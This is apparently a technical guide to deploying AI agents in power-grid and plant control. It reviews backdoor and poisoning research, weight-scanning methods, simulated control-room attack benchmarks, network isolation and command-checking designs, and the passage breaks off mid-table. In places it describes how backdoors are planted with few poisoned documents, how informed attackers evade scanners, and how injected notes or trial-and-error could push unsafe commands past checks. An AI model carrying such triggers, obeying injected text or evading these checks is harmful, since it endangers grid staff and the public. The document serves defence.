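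A power station that tested GLM-5.2 with only public attacks would have recorded a perfect score. CAISI had already concluded from earlier experiments that hijacking tests must adapt to each model, because a system that resists known attacks may be vulnerable to new ones. The GLM-5.2 result also shows that knowing a model's country of origin is a poor substitute for testing it. The comparison with American models is slightly uneven, because CAISI tested those with their suppliers' extra filters switched on.

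Other evaluations were narrower. The DeepSeek V4 Pro evaluation measured only capability and cost, not vulnerability to hijacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint project with the UK's AI Security Institute, examined how well Moonshot AI's newest model can attack computers. In a simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the attack on average, against step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Greater hacking skill means that a hijacked agent could do more damage on a badly protected network, though it is not a sign of a backdoor. The American models are the greater concern in this respect.

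CAISI measures political bias separately. In the 2025 evaluation, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 percent of party talking points when CAISI asked in Chinese, but only 7 percent in English. Political bias hardly affects a question about a pump coupling, but the Kimi result shows that a model can behave differently in different languages. The transmission company in Example B should therefore test the agent in every language that its dispatchers and neighbouring operators use.

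A political subject can also affect technical work. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes an experiment with the full DeepSeek-R1 model. The American security company gave the model 50 programming tasks, each with 121 different descriptions of who the program was for, such as a company in Taiwan. It sent each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts. A second language model scored the code for security flaws. Checked against a person's scores for 85 of the answers, it was 91 percent accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

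When the prompt did not describe the customer, 19 percent of R1's programs had serious flaws. For the same tasks, the figure rose to 27.2 percent when the prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. R1 also refused 45 percent of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China.

The model answered each description 250 times, so the Tibetan figure represents 68 flawed programs, about 20 more than the usual rate would produce. If the baseline also rests on 250 answers, a gap that wide would occur by chance about one time in 35, so a few should appear among 120 descriptions. The overall pattern is more convincing than this one number, because CrowdStrike found significantly less secure code for several subjects the party considers sensitive, including the Uyghurs and Falun Gong.

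CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek probably did not train the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training the model to follow party values may have taught it to associate certain names with something bad, which then made its work worse more generally. CrowdStrike did not test this explanation, but it fits the results better than sabotage does, because a saboteur would gain little from an eight-point rise in flaws that appears when a customer mentions Tibet.

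An operator can run a small version of the experiment by giving the model the same tasks with and without the company's name, country and type of plant, and comparing the results. The operator would need about 400 programs from each version of the tasks to have a good chance of detecting a rise from 19 to 27 percent.

None of these results is evidence that a Chinese developer planted sabotage. CAISI did not search for hidden triggers in its published tests, so they do not rule out sabotage either. Stronger evidence of intent would be records and testimony from inside the developer, or a phrase that reliably makes the model carry out a specific harmful act and has no innocent explanation in its training. Even a confirmed trigger might not show who planted it, because outsiders can plant one too.

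### Planting a behaviour with 250 documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of a model's training text to poison it. If that were true, large models would be hard to poison, since their training sets contain hundreds of billions of words or more. Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute conducted the study jointly.

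The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The researchers wanted the finished model to write gibberish whenever the phrase appeared and to behave normally otherwise.

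The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text. An attacker could write 250 web pages in an afternoon, but would also have to get them into the developer's training set.

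The experiment used gibberish, a simple and harmless response, and a model might need more examples to learn something as complicated as a plausible but unsafe switching order. The researchers did not test the much larger models that companies now sell. In a separate test, they trained existing models to switch from English to German in response to a trigger, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the training data.

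The same was true when they fine-tuned finished models to comply with harmful requests. This matters to a power company that fine-tunes a model on its own records, because adding more clean work orders may not dilute the bad ones. The company should control who can add documents to the training set and keep a copy of every document it uses.

As Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) notes, planted behaviour can survive later training that is meant to make a model safe.

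### Looking for a backdoor in the weights

Ordinary tests can miss a trigger, so researchers have tried to find signs of one inside the model. All three methods below need the model's weights. A power station can therefore scan the Chinese open-weight model in Example A, but the transmission company in Example B can scan its American model only if the developer or the product's supplier provides the weights.

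| Method | What the tester needs | Planted backdoors found | Clean models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | The weights, and a safe place to run the model | 36 of 41 with a fixed response | 0 of 13 |
| Khilar's weight comparison | The weights, a trusted base model, about five clean fine-tuned copies | 14 of 14 ordinary ones, none of 24 from two kinds of informed attacker | 0 of 6 after an adjustment, 2 of 6 without it |
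| Haselhorst and colleagues' activation matching | The weights, a clean reference model, a large set of prompts | No yes-or-no result, only a ranking of suspicious prompts | No rate |

Microsoft's scanner relies on models memorising parts of their training text. Its researchers found that a poisoned model tends to repeat the poisoned examples when given only the markers that normally open a conversation. The scanner collects this leaked text, looks for recurring phrases, and inserts each one into ordinary prompts to measure its effect. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make its output unusually predictable.

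*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports this scanner's error rates. The scanner missed five of 41 backdoors with a fixed response, about 12 percent, and was less reliable with six models that responded to the trigger by writing varied insecure code. It raised no false alarms in 13 clean models, which, by the same method as the rule of three, is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 21 percent.

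Suppose an operator thinks there is a 1-in-100 chance that a model has a backdoor of this kind. After a clean scan, the chance falls to about 1 in 800. That is useful, but the calculation does not cover a backdoor that changes draft switching orders in varied ways, because such orders are not fixed responses. The largest model in Microsoft's tests had 14 billion parameters, while DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion.

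*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method that looks for the trigger in the suspect model's weights, without running the model. The method subtracts the weights of a trusted base model from those of the fine-tuned suspect and measures how strongly the difference acts on each word or word fragment in the vocabulary. Fine-tuning always affects some words more than others, so the method compares each score with scores from harmless fine-tuned copies of the same base. In one example the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", and "ledger" ranked first out of 49,152 candidates. A tester could then try phrases containing that word.

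Khilar also built attacks against the method. Some left more of the model's early layers untouched and disguised the gap. All 16 models poisoned this way escaped detection, although the disguise sometimes also ruined the backdoor. In eight other models, training kept the suspicious score low while the backdoor still worked perfectly. An attacker who knows about the scanner can therefore defeat it. The main tests used models with about 360 million parameters, and Khilar makes no claim about models much larger than a billion.

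This method is of limited use for a foreign base model because it needs a base that the tester already trusts. With a product built like Composer 2, it might reveal something the American company added in fine-tuning, but nothing the Chinese developer put in the base, because the subtraction removes whatever the two models share.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) describes a test that requires a clean reference model, which need not be the suspect model's own base. The researchers train the reference model to imitate the suspect's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Because those prompts are unlikely to include the trigger for a hidden behaviour, the reference learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. The researchers then give both models 518 groups of other prompts and look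 for the groups on which their internal activity differs most.

Prompts close to the trigger in meaning also stand out, so the tester doesn't have to guess the exact phrase. The researchers score each ranking from 0 to 1, where 1 means the most relevant groups come first. For a backdoor that reacted to enthusiasm for Harry Potter, the better version of their method scored 0.78, against 0.18 for a random order. For a backdoor with a fixed code word, it scored only 0.40, against 0.17 for a random order. The researchers also tried to train a suspect model to evade the method, but couldn't without weakening the backdoor.

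The prompts have to include some near the trigger. The researchers used prompts on everyday subjects and added a few groups near the known triggers. A grid operator would need thousands of prompts about outages, relays and emergency procedures, and an expert to read the highest-ranked ones. The method also detected political censorship in Alibaba's Qwen2.5, so a high ranking can point to behaviour that a developer trained in to satisfy its government's rules. The tester still has to find out whether that behaviour could harm the plant.

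Cryptographers have proved that no practical inspection of the weights can find certain backdoors in some types of neural network. Khilar points out that these proofs assume the attacker constructs the weights directly. They may not apply to an attacker who only poisons the training text, and one recent theoretical argument suggests that backdoors planted that way can be found. But a developer has full control over its weights, so the proofs' assumption holds for a developer acting under a hostile government's orders.

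An operator should still scan any open-weight model it plans to use near a control room. A positive result would be a strong reason to reject the model or investigate further, but a negative result would not be a reason to give it wider powers.

### A simulated control room under attack

Testing can measure a model's resistance to hostile messages more directly, because the testers can write the messages themselves. In *NRT-Bench*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) did this in a simulated nuclear control room. They work at AIM Intelligence, a South Korean company, and KAERI, the country's atomic energy research institute.

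Five copies of one language model play the control-room crew: a senior operator with final authority, a reactor operator, a turbine operator, a field operator, and a safety adviser. A conventional program simulates the plant and tracks six critical safety functions, such as cooling the reactor core, that the plant must maintain to stay safe. Another simple program stands in for the human who must approve the more serious actions.

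The attacker sends up to ten messages in a session and receives a summary of each one's effect. The session counts as a successful attack only if the simulated plant loses a critical safety function. This is a clearer measure than having another language model judge whether the crew wrote something dangerous.

Lee and colleagues replayed the same 149 recorded attack sessions against four models.

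| Model | Developer's country | Sessions that lost a safety function | Sessions that defeated only this model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | United States | 13 (8.7%) | 7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | United States | 17 (11.4%) | 13 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | China | 17 (11.4%) | 8 |
| Gemma 4 26B | United States | 18 (12.1%) | 9 |

The Chinese model did about as well as the American ones. Fifty sessions defeated at least one model, but none defeated all four. From the published counts, 37 defeated exactly one model, 11 defeated two and 2 defeated three. Lee and colleagues describe the failures as nearly disjoint, and suggest that requiring unanimous approval of each action from a panel of different models could block these attacks. In theory, such a panel would have stopped every attack in the recorded sessions.

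That result is close to what we would expect if the models failed independently of one another. In that case, with each model failing at its own rate, about 55 sessions would defeat at least one model, and the chance of any session defeating all four would be about 2 percent. Lee and colleagues also tested each model with only one random seed, so it is unclear whether a model would fail in the same sessions again. If not, some of the apparent difference between models is due to chance.

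A panel would still help against independent failures, but an attacker can prepare messages that work on several models at once. The panel members must also be different models, not just products from different suppliers.

In a second experiment, Lee and colleagues tested safeguards on two of the models, using newly generated attacks. With ten extra layers of rules, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 27.1 to 20.2 percent on GPT-5.4 mini but rose from 36.4 to 38.5 percent on Claude Haiku 4.5. The two models differed more when the researchers added the safety adviser to the full set of rules, with the plant starting in its normal state. The share fell from 20.8 to 1.4 percent with GPT-5.4 mini and rose from 33.3 to 43.1 percent with Claude Haiku 4.5.

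The adviser runs on the same model as the rest of the crew. In the logs, the Claude adviser approved many requests that the GPT adviser vetoed. Each of these percentages comes from 72 sessions. With the adviser, successful attacks on GPT-5.4 mini fell from 15 to 1, which is unlikely to be chance. Successful attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 24 to 31, but chance alone would produce a difference that large more than one time in five. The evidence that the safeguard helped one model is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it harmed the other. In either case, a supplier cannot test a safeguard with one model and assume that it will work with the next.

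The new attacks also succeeded far more often than the recorded ones. Across all the settings in the second experiment, they defeated GPT-5.4 mini in 23.7 percent of sessions and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 37.5 percent, even though Claude Haiku 4.5 had the best score on the recorded attacks. The two sets of sessions differ in other ways, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but an operator that chose a model by its score on a fixed set of attacks could easily choose the wrong one.

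NRT-Bench does not measure how often a real plant would fail. The simulator describes the plant in text and does not reproduce reactor physics. Its approval program follows fixed rules, whereas a human supervisor could telephone a colleague or become suspicious after repeated odd messages. Every session is an attack, so the 8.7 percent figure cannot be used as a rate for ordinary shifts. The crew can also carry out minor actions without approval, while the agent in Example B can only draft.

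For Example B, the transmission company would need a similar test based on its own grid. Testers would write new attacks against the exact combination of model and safeguards the company plans to use, run each attack several times, and count the unsafe drafts that reach the dispatcher's screen.

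## Isolating the model and controlling its updates

Since no test can rule out a backdoor, an operator must also limit which systems the model can reach and who has access to it. Both depend largely on where the model runs, so the table compares four hosting arrangements. The entries are based on who controls the machine, and a contract or local law could change some of them.

| Arrangement | Who can read the data | Who can change the model | Who can stop the service |
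|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign-hosted service | The supplier, and possibly its government | The supplier, perhaps without notice | The supplier, its government, or anyone who cuts the connection |
| Foreign weights on a domestic cloud | The cloud company, and possibly domestic authorities | The cloud company or the product's supplier | The cloud company, domestic authorities, or anyone who cuts the connection |
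| Foreign weights on the operator's business network | The operator's staff, or an intruder on that network | The operator's administrators, or an intruder with their passwords | The operator, or an intruder |
| Foreign weights on an isolated machine | A few named staff | The same staff, using files they carry in | The operator, or someone in the room |

Moving the weights to a domestic cloud removes the foreign developer from all three columns, because the developer cannot reach a copy held there. The operator then has to trust the cloud company. If the operator rents a server and uploads the weights itself, it can at least check their hash. If it pays for a ready-made service, it sees only the model's name and cannot tell whether the cloud company has switched to a quantised copy.

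The document assistant in Example A runs on the station's business network, which also carries email and web traffic. The joint guidance of December 2025, led by CISA and ASD's ACSC (the Australian government's cyber security centre), lists network diagrams, asset inventories and schematics among the data that most need protection, because they stay useful to an attacker for years. The station should therefore block the assistant's server from the internet and keep the most sensitive drawings out of the assistant's library.

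Running a Chinese model on an isolated machine in a European control room exposes less information to foreigners than using an American model hosted in the United States, but the risk of planted behaviour is the same in all four arrangements.

Isolation also restricts the choice of model. Developers offer many of the most capable American models only as hosted services, so the company in Example B may have to accept a weaker model or persuade its supplier to install a hosted model on the company's premises. The model must also fit on local hardware. At one byte per weight, DeepSeek-R1 needs about 671 gigabytes of memory, spread over several expensive processors, while a model with 14 billion weights needs about 14 gigabytes and fits on one processor.

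### Getting data out of the control network

If the supplier agrees to install the agent's weights in the company's own building, the agent still needs current grid data, which only the control network has. Every few seconds, the EMS writes a snapshot to a sending server, which passes it through a one-way gateway to a receiving server beside the agent. In a common design, the gateway has a light source on the control side of an optical fibre and only a light sensor on the other, so no software mistake or stolen password can make the sensor transmit.

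The sending server gets no confirmation that a snapshot arrived, so it numbers the snapshots and sends each one more than once. The receiving server raises an alarm if a number is missing. The agent should print the snapshot's time on every draft and stop drafting when the snapshot is too old.

CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to push data out of the control network rather than give an AI system permanent access to fetch it, because an intruder could use the same access to get in. Where data must cross to the business network, they recommend one-way transfers and staging servers that keep an audit record.

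The UK's National Cyber Security Centre led a companion document, *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, published in January 2026. It recommends copying the plant's store of past measurements outward and letting other systems query the copy. Software settings can enforce one-way traffic in the simplest cases, but someone can change them by accident, so the document suggests using hardware instead where the threat is high.

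In Example B, the agent's drafts cannot return through a one-way gateway, so the dispatcher needs a second screen connected to the agent's side and has to enter the order in the EMS herself. This takes longer, and she may mistype a number. A second gateway pointing inward, with a program on the control side to read the drafts, would avoid the retyping, but NCSC calls this design an "anti-pattern" because an attacker could use the inward gateway to exploit a flaw in that program. Where data must come in, the agency expects hardware to check its structure before any software on the trusted side reads it.

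### Closing the other paths

The agent's machine should allow only a short list of connections, such as those with the receiving server and the dispatcher's second screen. Software often contacts its maker to check a licence, report errors or look for updates, so the company has to find these functions and turn them off. CISA and ASD's ACSC note that some industrial devices with built-in AI may need an internet connection to work at all, and advise buyers to ask whether a product can run on their premises without one. The company can check the supplier's answer by unplugging the network cable for a week during testing.

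Pickle is the main concern among file formats that can run hidden code. This Python format stores instructions for rebuilding an object, and those instructions can include any program the file's author chose. According to *SafePickle* (2026), 95 percent of the malicious models that researchers have observed on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, used pickle. Safetensors is a safer alternative. PyTorch's *Safetensors* describes a file made up of a short header followed by raw numbers, with nothing for the computer to execute. *PickleBall* (2025) reports that independent auditors have examined the format and that people generally consider it secure.

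Even when a model file is in a safe format, the program that loads it can have security flaws. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) describes six previously unknown flaws in tools advertised as loading complete models securely. Each flaw let a malicious file run code, and some of the tools used formats that supposedly held only data. The company should therefore first open a new download on a disposable computer that has no connection to anything important.

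The company should hash every file in the download. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) showed that a file bundled with the weights can change a model's behaviour while the weights stay the same. If the company needs a quantised model, it should make one from the developer's original weights rather than download one made by a third party.

Somebody then has to carry the files to the isolated machine. In April 2026, CISA and four other American departments and agencies published *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology*, which covers control networks in general and adds practical detail to the AI guidance. Zero trust means that no user or computer gets access merely for being inside the network. The guide identifies removable media as a major route for attacks on isolated systems, and recommends checking digital signatures before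 anyone can use the files, limiting who may handle the media, and auditing their use.

The guide also advises against connecting the login systems of the business and control networks. It cites Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that steals credentials from business networks. If the control network accepts the same credentials, the intruders can log in there too. The agent should have its own account, with permission only to read certain data. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend that logs identify the AI separately from people and other machines, so that investigators can tell what it did. The supplier's technicians also need separate accounts, which the company should enable only for agreed maintenance.

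Nothing on the agent's side should have a route to the plant controllers. NCSC advises that monitoring and analysis systems should have no direct control over equipment. Until a company can install a one-way gateway, it can use a firewall that examines the content of each message, allowing requests to read measurements and blocking commands to change settings. This protection is weaker because the firewall must be configured correctly and recognise every command.

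In 2026, misconfigured tests let American models reach external systems that were supposed to be off limits, so someone other than the installer should verify the isolation. The inspector can try to open connections from the agent's machine in every way its software allows, while recording traffic at the network boundary. The inspection should also cover the hardware, since a machine may contain an undocumented radio, as some Chinese inverters reportedly did. One inspection at installation is not enough, because CISA warns in the zero trust guide that people can bridge an air gap (a complete physical separation between networks) and misconfigure the software that separates networks.

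### Leaving sensitive details out of prompts

To propose a redispatch for the city's two lines, the agent needs only their limits, their present flows and a list of the generators that could change output, not the city's name, the substations' addresses or a diagram of the rest of the grid.

A conventional program can remove such details before the model reads the prompt. It replaces each name with a code, such as "Line 7", and keeps the list of codes within the company. When the model returns a draft, the program restores the names. A mistake here could attach a correct order to the wrong line, so the program should reject any draft containing a code that is not on the list. The company should also test the agent with the program in place.

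Removing names only partly protects the company from a hosted model's supplier. The supplier knows who its customer is, and in many countries the routes of high-voltage lines are public. An analyst with enough of the company's prompts could match the coded lines to a map by their number, capacity and connections. The company can protect itself better by running the power-flow program on its own machines and sending only details of the overloaded line and the available generators.

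No outsider reads the prompts on an isolated machine in normal use, but the prompts remain in logs and backups. If the agent crashes, the supplier may ask for those logs, and an engineer may email them. Requiring someone to review log files before they leave the building prevents this leak, which a one-way gateway does not stop.

Voltages and flows change constantly, but a model trained on them may retain the data in statistical form, as CISA and ASD's ACSC point out. If the company fine-tunes the agent on its own records, it should guard the new weights as carefully as the records, and its contract should prohibit the supplier from training on those records.

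### Replacing one version with another

An operator that holds the weights can decide when to change them, and should follow a fixed procedure.

1. Freeze the current version by turning off automatic updates and making its files read-only.
2. Record the hash of every file, store the list on another machine, and check the files against it each time the model starts.
3. Test the replacement offline, on a separate machine, with the full set of tests from the original admission.
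4. Run the replacement beside the old version on the same live data, but show its drafts only to the engineers who are assessing it.
5. Install it at one site and wait before installing it at the others.
6. Keep the old version ready to run, and practise going back to it.

Running the two versions side by side exposes the new one to situations the testers did not think of. If the agent in Example B makes 200 proposals a day, a month gives 6,000 pairs to compare. If the two proposals differ in a way that matters in 5 percent of pairs, engineers have ten pairs a day to read, which is manageable. A new fault that affects 1 proposal in 1,000 would almost certainly appear within the month. A fault that affects 1 in 10,000 would have a 55 percent chance of not appearing in that time (0.9999^6000). The comparison also misses mistakes that both versions make.

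Testing the new version requires either a second set of processors or a recording of the day's snapshots that it can work through at night. The recording is cheaper and works almost as well, since the dispatcher doesn't act on the new version's drafts during the test.

Installing an update at one site first limits the effect of a common-mode failure. If the sixty 50-megawatt plants described earlier used a model that could change their output, a bad update installed everywhere on the same night could cause the loss of 3,000 megawatts, compared with 50 if it were installed at only one plant. The company might then move to five plants, twenty and finally all sixty, waiting at each stage until the model has run under a variety of conditions. Staging gives little protection against a backdoor set to act on a date after the last installation.

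To be able to return to an earlier version of the model, the company has to save the prompt, document index and server software along with the weights, because the old weights may not work with newer versions of these. CISA advises operators in the zero trust guide to make a full backup immediately before and after any change to a control system, and to test regularly that they can restore it. It also recommends that engineering, safety, operations and maintenance staff review a change before anyone approves it. For a change of weights, the reviewers should include somebody who has read the test results.

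### When a security fix cannot wait

This procedure might take two months, during which a known security flaw may stay unfixed. NCSC uses the term "self-established obsolescence" for a device whose owner has chosen not to update it, because it is as vulnerable as one whose maker no longer supports it. But installing updates quickly can also let an attacker in, as SolarWinds' customers found.

The conflict is limited because most urgent fixes concern the software around the model. A file of weights contains no program to repair, and the company can update the operating system, the software that runs the model and the gateway's servers while the weights stay frozen. New software can slightly alter a model's answers, for example by rounding numbers differently, so the company should run a shorter version of its tests after each update. New weights may resist prompt injection better than the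 old ones, which is a good reason to start the full procedure but seldom justifies skipping it.

How long a fix can wait depends on who can reach the flaw. If an attacker has a 1 percent chance per day of exploiting a flaw in a gateway that faces the internet, the chance of a break-in during 30 days of testing is 26 percent. If the same flaw is on the isolated machine, an attacker first has to get into the building or onto the short list of permitted connections. If the daily chance there is 0.01 percent, the chance of a break-in over 30 days is 0.3 percent. If an untested update has a 1 percent chance of causing serious trouble, the company should update the gateway at once but test the isolated machine's update before installing it. These figures are invented, and nobody can estimate the real ones with much confidence, but the difference between the two machines is probably large.

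In the zero trust guide, CISA recommends updating devices at the network's edge more often than the equipment behind them. Updates to that equipment should normally wait for planned maintenance unless the danger is unusually great. Until a fix is installed, operators should watch the vulnerable machine more closely and restrict its connections further. They can also switch off the agent until the fix is ready, which is seldom possible with a plant controller.

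### A trigger in the permitted data

Complete isolation would prevent a foreign developer from sending the model commands, receiving its data or changing its weights, but it would not stop a backdoor whose trigger was already in the plant's data. The one-way gateway brings the agent measurements of the grid. If the model had learned in training to draft subtly harmful orders whenever frequency was low and demand was high, the company's own sensors would supply the trigger. This would not require a break-in, and an inspector checking the isolation would find nothing wrong.

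Such a backdoor would be harder to design than one that responds to a secret phrase. A developer that publishes its weights doesn't know how a particular company will format its measurements or name its lines, and it can't correct a trigger that fails or acts too early after publication. Dates and low frequency are easier to anticipate because they look much the same everywhere. A supplier that builds the agent for one company and sees its data formats during installation would have fewer of these difficulties.

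A trigger phrase or hidden instruction could also reach the model in the text it reads, such as a note in one of the outage requests that the agent in Example B receives from neighbouring companies. NCSC recommends that systems at network boundaries accept only data of an expected form. The company could let the agent read only the line's code and the start and end times from each request, and show the free-text note only to the dispatcher. This would block nearly all trigger phrases, but the agent would also miss useful information, such as a note that a crew will be working late, so the dispatcher would have to read every note.

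Replacing names with codes also disables any trigger that depends on the name of the company or a substation. A program could remove the date from some prompts, though not from those about scheduled outages. The agent needs voltage, frequency and flow values to make its proposals, so a backdoor that responds to those values would remain. Because the agent has no route to the breakers, any harmful proposal it drafted would appear on the dispatcher's screen like any other.

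## Checking each proposed action before it reaches equipment

A harmful command may look the same as a safe one on the dispatcher's screen. The command "Open line 14" is identical whether line 14 is nearly idle or is keeping a neighbouring line from overloading, and the breaker will open in either case. In the 2016 attack on Ukraine's grid, malware called Industroyer cut power to a fifth of Kyiv by sending ordinary commands to open circuit breakers, according to *Comprehensively Analyzing the Impact of Cyberattacks on Power Grids* (2023). Checking the format of these commands would not have stopped them, because they were correctly formed.

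An action check calculates what a command would do to the grid, regardless of why the agent proposed it. If opening line 14 would overload line 15, the command is unsafe whether the agent misread a table, followed an instruction hidden in an outage note or responded to a backdoor. This is especially useful with a foreign-origin model, because tests can't rule out a backdoor. Someone still has to look for the cause afterwards, since a backdoor calls for a different response from a single mistake.

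The method works only for commands whose effects a program can calculate. It does not help the fitter in Example A, because a power-flow program cannot check whether a bolt torque is right.

### TwinGridShield's command list and release rule

*TwinGridShield* (Rafy, August 2026) describes the clearest published design, a prototype that places a conventional program between a language model and the control software. The model can propose only four kinds of command.

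| Command | What the model must specify | What the program checks |
|---|---|---|
| Change a generator's output | Generator and megawatts | Generator and line limits |
| Open a line | Line | Whether part of the grid is cut off, line limits |
| Cut off customers | Place and fraction of demand | Limits on total and critical demand cut off |
| Do nothing | Nothing | Whether the grid is within its limits now |

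The list does not include closing a breaker, so it leaves out the most dangerous mistake in Example B, putting voltage on a line where a crew is working. A transmission company would have to add that command and check it against the outage schedule, because a power-flow calculation does not show where crews are working.

After checking the format, the program applies the command to a copy of the present grid and solves a DC power flow. Despite its name, this is a simplified calculation for an alternating-current grid. If a line loses almost no power as heat, the power it carries is

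P = V₁ × V₂ × b × sin(θ₁ − θ₂)

V₁ and V₂ are the voltages at the two ends, as fractions of their normal value. The angles θ₁ and θ₂ measure how far the wave of alternating voltage at one end runs ahead of the wave at the other. The susceptance, b, measures how readily the line carries power. *Error Accumulation using Linearized Models for Aggregating Flexibility in Distribution Systems* (2025) lists the simplifying assumptions: negligible resistance, voltages close to normal and small differences in angle. Both voltages then become 1, and the sine of a small angle is almost the same as the angle, which leaves

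P = b × (θ₁ − θ₂)

Engineers call each junction of lines, generators and customers a bus. At every bus, the power coming in must equal the power going out. Rafy writes these rules for the whole grid in two equations:

p = AᵀBAθ and f = BAθ

Here p lists the power that each bus supplies (negative where customers draw power), θ lists the angles, and f lists the flows on the lines. A records which buses each line connects, and B holds the susceptances. Since p is known, the program solves the first equation for the angles and uses them in the second to find the flows.

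It then checks whether the result belongs to the safe set, which contains every state of the grid that meets four conditions. The grid must stay connected and the equations must have a solution, no line may exceed its rating, every generator must stay between its minimum and maximum output, and the demand cut off must stay within its limits. The release rule is

G = 1 if the command is correctly formed and the predicted state is in the safe set, otherwise G = 0

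The program releases the command only if G is 1. Otherwise it withholds the command, lists the limits the command would have broken, and refers the decision to a person or a separately certified controller. It also logs every decision in a hash chain, so that later changes to the log can be detected.

Rafy proves that no released command can take the grid out of the safe set, assuming that every command passes through the check, the equipment carries out only released commands, and the calculation exactly predicts the quantities that define the safe set.

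A company can largely satisfy the first two assumptions through how it arranges its networks. In Example B, the dispatcher types the agent's order into the EMS herself, so the check belongs after that step, on the EMS side of the one-way gateway, where it would also catch a mistyped number. The third assumption never holds exactly, because every grid model contains errors.

### Three buses worked by hand

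Suppose the city in the running example draws its 1,200 megawatts from two power stations, one to the west producing 900 and one to the east producing 300. Each station has a line to the city, and a third line joins the stations. All three lines have the same susceptance, and each has a limit of 1,000 megawatts.

Only differences in angle matter, so we can set the city's angle to zero. Let W and E stand for the susceptance times the angle at the western and eastern stations. The line from the west to the city then carries W, the line from the east to the city carries E, and the line between the stations carries W − E. Each station's output must equal what leaves on its lines:

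West: W + (W − E) = 900

East: E − (W − E) = 300

Adding the equations gives W + E = 1,200. Subtracting the second from the first gives 3 × (W − E) = 600, so W − E = 200. W is therefore 700 and E is 500.

Suppose the agent proposes opening a line. Without that line, each station's power would have only one path to the city, so we can work out the remaining flows without algebra.

| Lines in service | West to city | East to city | Between the stations |
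|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 700 | 500 | 200, eastward |
| Line between the stations open | 900 | 300 | 0 |
| Line from the east to the city open | 1,200 | 0 | 300, westward |

If the agent sends a command to open the line between the stations, both remaining lines would stay within their limits, so the check releases the command. If the agent sends the same command but names the line from the east to the city, the eastern station's 300 megawatts would have to travel west first and share the western line with the other 900. This would put the western line a fifth over its limit, so the check blocks the command.

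### What happens when the grid model is wrong

Rafy tested TwinGridShield on a standard test grid with 14 buses, five generators and 20 lines and transformers. A configured random source, not a language model, generated the proposals. For 500 simulated attacks, Rafy set the source to choose an unsafe command with 84 percent probability, and it produced 421 unsafe commands. That count therefore does not measure how often a real attack would succeed against a language model.

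All 421 unsafe commands would have gone through with no check, and all of them passed a format check because every command was correctly formed. A text filter that looked for visible signs of injected instructions let through 210, mostly because it missed disguised instructions and those in retrieved procedures. TwinGridShield let none through, and it blocked no safe command in the whole experiment.

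The score of zero is limited evidence that the checks work, because Rafy used the same grid model, with the same line ratings, to decide which commands were unsafe and to check them. Even one unsafe release would have been a programming mistake. Rafy acknowledges this and treats a second experiment as the main test. In it, the program kept its original grid model while the simulated grid differed from that model.

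| Size of the error | Unsafe commands accepted when each load was wrong by up to this much | Unsafe commands accepted when real line ratings were lower by this much |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 1.94% | 10.24% |
| 10% | 4.02% | 16.85% |
| 20% | 5.63% | 30.09% |

Wrong loads did less harm than wrong ratings because some loads were too high and others too low, so their effects on a line partly cancelled out, while the rating errors were all in the same direction. In the three-bus example, suppose the western line can carry only 800 megawatts, perhaps because hot weather makes it sag. The check still uses 1,000, so it releases the command to open the line between the stations, and the western line then carries 900 megawatts, 100 more than it safely can. Using lower ratings all year would prevent this but would also block safe commands on cool days.

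Suppose 1 percent of an agent's proposals are unsafe and the check accepts 30.09 percent of those. About 0.3 percent of all proposals would then be unsafe and pass the check. At 200 proposals a day, the agent would make 730 unsafe proposals a year, and about 220 would pass the check and reach the dispatcher for review. Such a check is useful, but it should not be the only safeguard.

Like the earlier calculation that multiplied the protective layers, this estimate covers only accidental, unrelated errors. An attacker who knows the western line's real limit can make the agent propose that one command every time, and the check will always accept it. The attacker also controls how often the agent proposes it, so the 1 percent no longer holds either.

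An attacker without this knowledge could still find a gap by trial and error. If each unsafe attempt had an independent 30 percent chance of passing, five attempts would have an 83 percent chance of at least one success. Each rejection comes with a list of the limits the action broke, which would help the attacker if the agent could read it. The company should show that list only to its staff and suspend the agent after a few rejections.

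### When the agent and the check share false data

Someone could also corrupt the measurements the check relies on. Xia (2026) studied this in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, using a simulated local grid with 26 solar installations. In each case, the operator was limiting the output of some installations and had to decide whether to let them produce more, which would raise the voltage. An attacker controlled the readings the solar equipment reported, and both the proposer and the check used those readings to estimate the state of the grid. A local grid is outside the bulk-power system, but a transmission company's check could fail in the same way.

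| Method of checking | Unsafe requests approved under attack | Safe requests rejected without an attack |
|---|---|---|
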